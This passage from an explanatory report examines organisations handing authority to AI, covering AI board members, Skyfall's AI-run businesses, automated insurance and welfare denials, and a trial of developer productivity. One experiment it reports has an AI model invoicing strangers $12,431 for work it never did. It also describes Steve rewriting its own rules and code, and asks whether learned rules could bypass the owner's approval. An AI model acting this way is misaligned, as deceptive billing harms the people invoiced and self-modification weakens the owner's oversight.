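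NetDragon makes the "digital human" technology behind Tang Yu, so it benefits from the title even if Tang Yu decides very little. When an industry forum in Guangzhou named Tang Yu China's best virtual employee of 2024, a NetDragon manager accepted the award.

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate worth $238 billion according to Fortune (2024), gave its AI system a more limited role. In February 2024 it created a board seat for an AI observer called Aiden Insight. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes the position as non-voting, so the directors can ignore Aiden. According to IHC (2024), the system analysed business data, financial reports and market trends at its first meeting, in May 2024. IHC later reported that Aiden was also "executing strategic tasks", which could mean anything from drafting a memo to moving money. A new version in 2025 added a live news feed,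 a tool for looking up financial figures and a way to analyse all of the company's assets, according to Fergana News, an outlet that covers Central Asia. These are tools an analyst would use, and none of them lets Aiden make decisions.

IHC's announcement also advertised the supplier, naming the Emirati AI company G42 as the provider, in collaboration with Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both IHC and G42.

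### A vote in Kazakhstan and a ministry in Albania

Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that manages Kazakhstan's national companies, put an AI system called SKAI on its board in September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine*, reported that it could vote on strategic and financial decisions.

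In its report for 2025, the fund treats SKAI as a full member in some respects. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members, each with a joining date. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, counts "eight people", although only seven of the members on the fund's list are human. But SKAI isn't among the four directors the fund lists as independent. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and a human director who was similarly dependent on Kazakhtelecom would have trouble qualifying as independent.

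SKAI has one vote, and a single vote rarely changes a result. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so its vote could have broken a three-to-three tie. By the end of 2025 the board had seven human members, so its vote could at most turn a four-to-three majority into a tie. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as the fund's only shareholder, chooses the members and can replace SKAI like any other.

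The people who configure SKAI may have more power than SKAI itself. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that people would write the system's prompts and that outsiders would never learn how the prompts were framed. An official who could choose the prompt before a close vote would in effect have a board vote without being a member, or a second vote if he was already a member.

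SKAI's first meeting gave little sign of independent judgement. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), Bektenov stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers. SKAI then supplied figures showing that the fund's purchases from them had risen by 75%, to 721 billion tenge. The account mentions SKAI's voting rights but describes no vote. Samruk-Kazyna reports that the system has taken part in six board meetings since its launch, and in August 2026 the fund's board page still listed it. SKAI's voting record, together with its prompts and the human members' votes, would show whether it has ever disagreed with the prime minister.

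Another of the fund's plans attracted less attention but could shift more authority to AI. Samruk-Kazyna already uses more than 35 AI agents in areas such as procurement, finance and legal support. It intends to extend them to its portfolio companies and wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. If Park is right that a system can gain real authority by preparing the options, these agents could influence thousands of decisions that never reach the board.

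SKAI was useful to the fund's leaders and to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He had promised in early September 2025 to make Kazakhstan a "digital country" within three years, and the fund presented SKAI to him at a technology forum a few weeks later. The fund also needed to improve its reputation. According to Fergana News, critics had long complained about its opaque procurement and unqualified appointees, and Tokayev had ordered a review in 2022. Polovinko saw the appointment as an attempt to satisfy several of the president's wishes at once. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana called it "a publicity stunt", though one thought the system could do useful work if the fund trained it on well-structured data.

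In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that this would free them from corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept formal authority. It is also hard to see how Diella could cast a vote in cabinet. Rama got worldwide attention for a promise to fight corruption while Albania was negotiating to join the European Union.

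Diella's real authority depends on whether officials may depart from its assessment of a bid, and on who sets the criteria it applies. If officials must follow the assessment, whoever sets the criteria largely controls tenders, and corruption could move to that stage of the process. The appointment alone doesn't show that Diella has awarded a contract, since Rama described a gradual transfer that was still to come.

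None of the people who made these appointments gave up their own positions. SKAI filled a seat that had just become vacant, IHC created a new one for Aiden, and Rama remained prime minister. A leader who appoints an AI as a subordinate or colleague gets the attention and can still overrule it.

### A startup that buys businesses for its AI to run

Skyfall AI, a startup based in San Francisco and Toronto, wants AI to run whole companies day to day. Two of its founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, co-founded Maluuba, a research lab that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, put an AI in charge and double the revenue within six months.

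The AI was to control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. According to PYMNTS, people would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the acquisition documents, setting up the bank account and filing taxes. Pasupalak said the first acquisition target would be run by its owner or have one to five workers, who would get a "generous departure package" (BetaKit, *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, 2026). The AI would therefore manage few people or none.

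UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) criticises the plan because a chief executive's main job is to get hundreds of people to understand a decision and act on it, which a tiny software firm doesn't require, so if the AI succeeds, the test will only have shown that running such a firm was mostly administration. This is a good reason not to apply the result to a large company, but it matters less for who would hand over authority, because the owner of a one-person business needs nobody's consent to let an AI run it, and there are many such businesses.

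Skyfall had first tried its ideas on a game it built, a simulator in which players run an amusement park. It found that humans did several times better than the leading language models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Skyfall's proposed remedy is a "world model", a program that predicts how a business will respond to a decision. The company builds the model from business records to represent how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. For example, the AI can use it to compare a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors but few buyers with one aimed at likely buyers. The AI makes a forecast, acts, compares the result with the forecast and corrects the model.

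On 9 November 2026 Skyfall AI announced that its AI system Steve was running three small digital businesses it had acquired. Skyfall called Steve "the world's first AI CEO", though Tang Yu had been appointed four years earlier. It also offered $2 million to buy five more startups, which would run "completely autonomously" on Steve. In the same announcement, Skyfall said that a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions.

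### What Steve may do without asking

Steve's authority depends on a part of the system called the policy engine. Before an action runs, the engine compares it with an ordered list of rules. It looks at the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers, and produces one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Steve acts at once | Nothing |
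| Run and notify | Steve acts and informs the owner | Can respond afterwards |
| Request approval | Steve waits | Approves or refuses |
| Block | Steve may not act | Nothing, unless she changes the rule |

In Skyfall AI's example, the owner lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically, and the engine holds any larger refund until the owner decides. Steve therefore has executive authority over small refunds but can only propose larger ones.

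This defines authority more precisely than the arrangement for Luna at Andon Market, where the main limit was a budget. It still leaves gaps. A limit on each refund doesn't cap the total, so unless another rule stops it, a faulty agent could issue 400 refunds of $30 and lose $12,000 without asking anyone. "Run and notify" helps only if the owner reads the message in time and can undo the action. The engine checks actions, so it will not alert her to a customer whom Steve never answered.

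Some of the rules don't come from the owner. Skyfall says that the engine also applies rules "learnt over time", and that Steve changes its own code, tests and division of labour as it gains experience. In one case, an agent responsible for growth and an agent responsible for engineering kept passing the same website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to make it. Steve then rewrote its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. The fix was sensible, but it also changed who decides within the business. Skyfall says that the policy engine governs these changes and keeps them within the owner's limits. An owner would want to know whether a learned rule can ever move an action from "request approval" to "run", and whether she would be told.

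### The claim that revenue more than doubled

Skyfall AI reports that the first business's monthly revenue has grown 2.3-fold over the last quarter. Stanciuc, who received the figures from Skyfall before the launch, gives the same increase more precisely, as 127.7%. Skyfall says the second business has stabilised after five years of decline, while Stanciuc reports that its revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third business had been using Steve for a week.

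The 2.3-fold growth is Skyfall's own claim about a business it has not named. Skyfall measures the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve has run the business for "over two months", so some of the increase could have come before the handover. The increase could also be small in absolute terms if the business started small. For example, a business with ten customers who each pay $100 a month would grow 2.3-fold by adding 13 more at the same price.

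To check the claim, an outside auditor would need the name of the business, in confidence if necessary, and the date Steve took over. She would also need bank and payment records for at least a year before that date, to see whether revenue was already rising. The records should show customer payments minus refunds and exclude any money from Skyfall. Skyfall plans a public dashboard of each business's goals, decisions and results, but the dashboards will also be anonymous, so readers won't be able to compare them with bank statements.

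An experiment shows why the auditor should count only money that has arrived. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The lab voided the invoices. A dashboard that counted them would have shown a promising business, but all seven models had zero revenue. The lab spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on other purchases. The result doesn't contradict Skyfall's figures, because the lab's agents had to start without products or customers, while Steve took over existing businesses.

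Even real growth would not prove that Steve caused it. Skyfall might have bought a neglected business that any attentive new owner would have improved, for example by raising prices or repairing the sign-up page. The best test would be to buy a group of similar businesses, randomly assign each to Steve or a human manager, give them all the same marketing budget, and publish the results for every business. The test should compare profits after deducting the cost of running Steve and of the hours Skyfall's staff spent on approvals and repairs.

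Skyfall is also an unusual owner because it wants to sell Steve, the system whose larger decisions it approves. Its investors also have an interest in how Steve is portrayed. *Beyond the Next Word*, by the Skyfall investor NextView Ventures, promotes the idea of a real company running "with almost no one at the wheel". Pasupalak told BetaKit that the opportunity was "in the trillions". With so much to gain from a successful demonstration, Skyfall, like Andon Labs, could reasonably accept losses that an ordinary owner could not.

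UNLEASH quotes Suleman, Skyfall's technology chief, as saying, "Humans should always remain responsible in some capacity." The article asks in what capacity, and warns that a company stops learning if the machine makes the decisions and a human only bears the consequences. The owner in the refund example has the power to change course, but she may not notice that she needs to, because the system is meant to save her from following the daily work.

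### Executives who keep the office and use AI to extend their reach

Some executives instead plan to use AI to make more decisions themselves. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is training an AI agent to help him do his job, and a virtual copy of himself that can be present throughout the company at once. Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, has described an "intelligence layer", a central AI that everyone in the company would report to.

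Such a system could take a lot of real authority from middle managers. A chief executive who wants to know why sales fell in one region usually has to ask a division head, who asks a regional manager, and each of them chooses what to pass on. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate controls a decision when he knows the answer and she doesn't. Suppose an AI agent lets her find the answer in 60% of cases instead of 10%. A division head who knows the answer in 90% of cases then controls 36% of the decisions instead of 81%, though his title and formal powers haven't changed.

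A chief executive has much more to gain from an AI agent that works for her than from appointing an AI to her own job. If she gave up the job, she would lose status and control, so her private benefit from delegating would be negative. With an agent of her own, she keeps the job and gains control over decisions that middle managers used to make. She doesn't take their loss into account unless they resign or work less hard, so she may want the system even if it does little for the company.

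The company may lose some initiative as a result, because managers who expect interference have less reason to look for good projects. Managers may also have information that the system lacks. When Amazon tested the software that reassigns warehouse workers, which moved people between tasks every three minutes, one manager complained that it couldn't tell a big, fast worker from an older, smaller colleague. According to Dagens PS, Amazon told reporters that such comments came from a few managers early in the test and do not reflect how the system works today. UNLEASH similarly says that company data shows revenue and lost customers but not which procedures staff ignore.

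The chief executive may not gain all the authority that the managers lose. If she relies on the agent's summaries and can't check them, some of that authority goes to the agent and the people who configure it. A virtual copy of her makes this worse because it could answer questions in forty meetings on the same day. Staff might treat each answer as her instruction, although she would know nothing about most of them.

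### What directors may hand over

Company law limits the authority a board can give an AI system. Delaware's rules are the most important in the United States, because many large companies are incorporated there. Under Section 141(a) of its General Corporation Law, a corporation is managed by its board or under the board's direction. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware corporation could not give an AI a seat like SKAI's.

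Directors may delegate tasks, and no large company could function otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court considered how much they may delegate in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications had promised its chief executive, James Donald, general control over the company's management. If the board interfered unreasonably, he could leave and claim a large payout. A shareholder named Grimes argued that the directors had abdicated. The court agreed that directors may not give away their core management duties, but it found that this board had not done so. An informed decision to delegate is a business judgement, and the board could still overrule Donald, even if doing so would be expensive.

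By the same reasoning, a board could probably let an AI set prices or buy stock as long as it made the choice knowingly and could take the power back. This might still be allowed even if switching the system off would be very expensive, because the cost of overruling Donald didn't make his contract an abdication. The rule protects the board's formal authority, but a board can keep all of that authority and rarely use it.

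Kahl, who has written on directors' duties and AI, argues for a stricter limit, under which directors may delegate operations but must remain responsible for the criteria by which a company frames, prioritises and supervises its actions. On this view, a board that did not know how its AI system ranked options would have a problem even if it could switch the system off. Kahl expects the question to reach the courts mainly through Caremark claims, named after another Delaware case, from 1996. In these claims, shareholders accuse directors of failing to set up a system for monitoring the company, or of ignoring its warnings. The claims are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith. Directors who only skim a monthly report on the AI's decisions may be doing a poor job, but this falls far short of bad faith.

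The law is less clear on whether an AI system can be a chief executive than on whether it can be a director. Delaware's statute does not expressly require officers to be natural persons, but it assumes that a "person" holds each office, and software is not legally a person. A company can avoid the question by appointing a human as chief executive and having the AI do the work.

The owner of a small business has even more freedom. Many small businesses are limited liability companies, and Delaware law lets the members of these companies reduce or remove most of the duties that managers would otherwise owe them. A sole owner also has no other owners who could sue her for giving up control. She could let a system like Steve make the daily decisions, though she would still answer to customers, creditors and the tax office for what it did.

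## Insurance and welfare decisions automated to save money

Insurers and welfare agencies decide huge numbers of small cases, and paying someone to examine a case can cost more than the amount at stake. Software removes most of that cost. The people who choose the software also suffer little of the harm from its mistakes. Unlike the hotel company in the towel example, which loses money on a wrong order, an insurer that wrongly rejects a claim keeps money it owed, and the patient pays the bill.

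### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches

In many American states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file. Their system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a test or treatment wasn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for rejection, and a doctor signed the rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

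Company documents show that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that average speed. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 60 doctors.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who developed PxDx with his team, told ProPublica that rejecting a claim could cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse normally screened it and a doctor reviewed it. For cheap tests, it cost less to pay the claim. PxDx made rejection almost free, so small claims became worth rejecting. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system. Its staff estimated that it would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million,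 or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna added the test even though staff had acknowledged in their presentation that patients might pay more out of pocket and would have "a negative customer experience".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but gave no details. Muney, who defends the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, said that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims.

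With so little review by doctors, patient appeals were the main way to catch wrongful rejections. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If patients with good claims appealed no more often than the rest, at least 95% of wrongful rejections would stand. They probably do appeal more often, but even if only one rejection in five was wrong, and every appeal came from that group and succeeded, three quarters of the wrongful rejections would still stand.

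Cigna also had little reason to want a higher catch rate. Suppose it wrongly rejects a hundred claims of $300 each. If five patients appeal and win, it pays $1,500 instead of $30,000. Under the rule for one delegated decision, an uncaught error is a loss, but here the insurer, or the employer whose health plan it administers, saves money from it. Muney argues that refusing unneeded care benefits everyone by lowering health costs, which may be true when the rejections are correct.

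Nick van Terheyden's case shows how much persistence an appeal could take. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no documented deficiency before the test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, and most patients would find it harder to argue that a test was necessary.

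Nobody outside Cigna knows how many PxDx rejections were wrong. In a letter to the company, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed to Cigna's denials of a different kind of request, for approval before treatment. About 80% of those denials are overturned, according to ProPublica. That is a reason to investigate PxDx, but the rate for PxDx could be different. Two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, one over an ultrasound and the other over a vitamin D test. They allege that PxDx let Cigna avoid the individual review by a doctor that the law requires, HealthLeaders reports. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others continue.

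### What the suit over nH Predict alleges

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns much larger bills. The model comes from NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital and sets a target date for discharge. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which older Americans receive their government-funded health benefits through a private insurer. In 2023 the families of two deceased members sued, and others later joined. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall at 91.

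The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the model to cut off care that patients needed, and that it knew the model had a 90% error rate. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), they also allege that the company set targets to keep employees from departing from the model's predictions. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* also reports claims that employees who didn't follow the model faced discipline or dismissal, and that plaintiffs had to pay as much as $70,000 out of pocket to continue their care.

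The allegation about targets draws on an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents show that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model projected. For a 20-day stay, that would let staff deviate from the projection by less than five hours. If the target existed and managers enforced it, staff had almost no real say over when a patient was discharged, despite their formal authority.

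The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only denials that were appealed, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, which reports the claim without naming the insurer. The complaint puts the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2%. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 would succeed. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. But if the 0.2% is accurate, appeals must correct only a very small share of wrongful denials, unless wrongful denials are extremely rare.

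UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company's decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria and the terms of the plan.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let two proceed, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. They are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. The plaintiffs argue that the plan documents promised decisions by clinicians. They could therefore win by showing that the model made the decisions, even if it was accurate.

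The court allowed the plaintiffs to demand records from UnitedHealth because the case depends on whether the insurer kept its contractual promises, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company filed the new answer three days later.

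A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. It accused Medicare Advantage insurers of replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain". The higher rate fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't settle their lawsuit, because the company could have tightened its rules for other reasons.

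### Medicare pays companies a share of the spending they avert

In January 2026 the US government began testing a similar approach in traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly. In six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Six technology companies use AI to help assess the requests.

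The government had reason to examine these services more closely. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, and a government inspector warned of fraud. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes much of the growth to higher prices, which a review of medical need does not directly address.

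A company earns money only when it refuses. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), issued by the agency that runs Medicare, sets the payment for refusing a request as follows:

payment = typical spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

Typical spending is what Medicare usually pays in that area when a patient has the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing on medical grounds in 2025, so that companies don't get credit for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how accurate and prompt the company is.

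If typical spending is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with a good quality score receives $225 for a refusal, and one with the worst score receives $202.50. The worst score therefore costs the company $22.50 per refusal, but it would earn nothing for an approval.

Other rules do more to discourage wrongful refusals. The company gets no payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and it is then approved. It must repay the money if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal. It must also cover the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests, and doctors may resubmit as often as they like. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the agency audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a company for poor performance.

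Most of these rules depend on someone challenging the refusal, so a company still gains from the errors that nobody contests. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed, it still collects $9,000 for the other 40, less the cost of the extra reviews. Patients are nevertheless better protected than Cigna's were, because a doctor who wants to provide a treatment has a reason to resubmit the request.

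CMS's own actuary warned the agency that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* quotes the warning. The newsletter campaigns against the programme, but the actuary's point also follows from the payment formula.

### Human review and the first results

Under WISeR, the software can approve a request by itself, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. This puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the patient. But the guide doesn't set a minimum time for the review, and the clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals.

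It is unclear how much the AI contributes. An engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that the software differs little from the text analysis that insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, but the agency's guide describes the process differently. He spoke anonymously, so his account needs confirmation. If he is right, the payment rules may matter more to patients than the AI does.

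The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme's first months. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS didn't postpone the launch. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct their problems.

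Figures from Texas give a rough idea of the catch rate. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. The physicians therefore reversed about 58% of those refusals (22 of 38 percentage points). The catch rate could be higher or lower than this, because some of the reversed refusals may have been correct decisions on incomplete paperwork, and nobody knows how many of the remaining refusals were wrong. The figures also cover only a short period in one state.

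Patients can suffer from a refusal even if it is later reversed. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, couldn't walk because of severe back pain. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Virtix took three weeks to refuse his injection and that getting it approved took another four. Reversing the refusal cancels Virtix's payment, but Edgerly had by then spent seven weeks in pain. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because of the new approval step, according to a KFF Health News report republished by CBS News. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, said that the programme "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

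The programme has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% in the first six months, and the other services that needed approval fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The comparison is good evidence that WISeR caused the fall, especially because services that needed no approval showed no significant change. But it doesn't show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary", which Neprash said was the key question they could not yet answer. The fall could come from doctors giving up on the paperwork as well as from correct refusals.

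The government keeps at least three quarters of the avoided spending and the companies get up to a quarter. Patients endure the pain and delay, and their doctors do the extra paperwork. CMS could measure the harm by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the share they would have approved.

### How Robodebt created debts that people did not owe

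From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a much simpler program, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. It applied a fixed rule to tax records and involved no machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported this income to Centrelink, the government's welfare office. The tax office held figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. The Robodebt system compared the two. Where the tax figure was higher, it sent the person a request to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the annual total without further details, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated her benefit.

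In an invented example, a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First half (13 fortnights) | Second half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
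| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit according to the averaged income | No claim | A$400 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, which creates a debt of A$2,600. Many people also had to pay a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to A$2,860.

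These errors tended to favour the government. People claim benefits mostly when they earn little, so spreading a year's income evenly overstates their earnings in the fortnights for which they received benefits. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns steadily all year, but such a person has less need of unemployment benefits.

### The missing checks and the ignored legal advice

Before Robodebt, a government employee examined a mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. Staff handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 a week. The government got this increase by dropping most of the human investigation and making recipients prove that they owed nothing. Some had to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Others never received the first letter because it went to an old address.

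A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated Robodebt and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised the removal of human involvement and heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

The commission found that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the law, which required benefits to be worked out from actual fortnightly income. The need to change the law was mentioned in an early version of the proposal but not in the version that went to cabinet. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected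 the findings against him.

Later warnings also had little effect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The ruling helped the person in that case, but it set no binding precedent and the tribunal didn't publish it, so the system kept applying the same rule to everyone else. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that the scheme was unlawful, but the department left it as a draft. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

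An appeal can therefore correct one decision without correcting the rule behind it. A human official who misreads the law affects the cases he handles, but the averaging rule repeated the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, and each person had to discover it separately.

### What Robodebt cost

In its 2015 budget, the government promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from tighter checks on welfare payments, and later measures raised the forecast for the scheme to about A$4.7 billion. These forecasts treated the debts as money that recipients owed, so the false debt of A$2,600 in the invented example would count as a gain of the same amount. As with Cigna's rejections, the results looked better when fewer errors were caught.

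When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission later put the scheme's net cost to the government at about A$565 million.

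Evidence from the commission led to a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. Added to the commission's figure, this brings the net cost to more than A$1 billion.

Murphy's figures also suggest that unlawful debts were rarely caught before people paid. About 88% of the people with unlawful debts had paid at least part of them. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the count may leave out people who had their debts cancelled early by sending in payslips. The refunds came years later, too late to help anyone who had borrowed money or gone without food to pay. The scheme appeared to save taxpayers money for a few years, but they then had to pay for the refunds, the compensation and the running of the scheme.

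## Whether managers overestimate what AI gains them

The forecasts for Robodebt overstated its savings by counting false debts as money owed. Managers in ordinary companies can overestimate the gain from AI in a less dramatic way, by failing to distinguish between what the system can do, how much work it speeds up and how much the organisation gains.

For example, an AI might take one minute to draft a contract that would take a lawyer two hours. If the lawyer then spends an hour and a half checking the draft, the work takes about a quarter less time. A law firm that bills by the hour then earns less, and the client's deal closes no sooner if the other side needs three weeks to reply either way.

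In the towel example, the purchasing manager believed the AI saved $40 an order when it saved $25. The best evidence on whether real people make this mistake comes from programming, because programmers' work leaves detailed records.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the speed-up from AI in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated beforehand how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

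The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer than they would have without it.

Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Outside experts were further off. Economists forecast a 39% cut in time and machine-learning experts 38%, although the researchers had described the trial to them in detail.

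Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease. If they were, a developer could sensibly prefer using AI even when it was slower, while the employer paid for the extra time.

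The measured slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools between February and June 2025. They also worked on old, complex projects they knew very well, where AI has least to add. The gap between belief and measurement may last longer than the slowdown, because even with a much better tool, users can't see how long the task would have taken without it.

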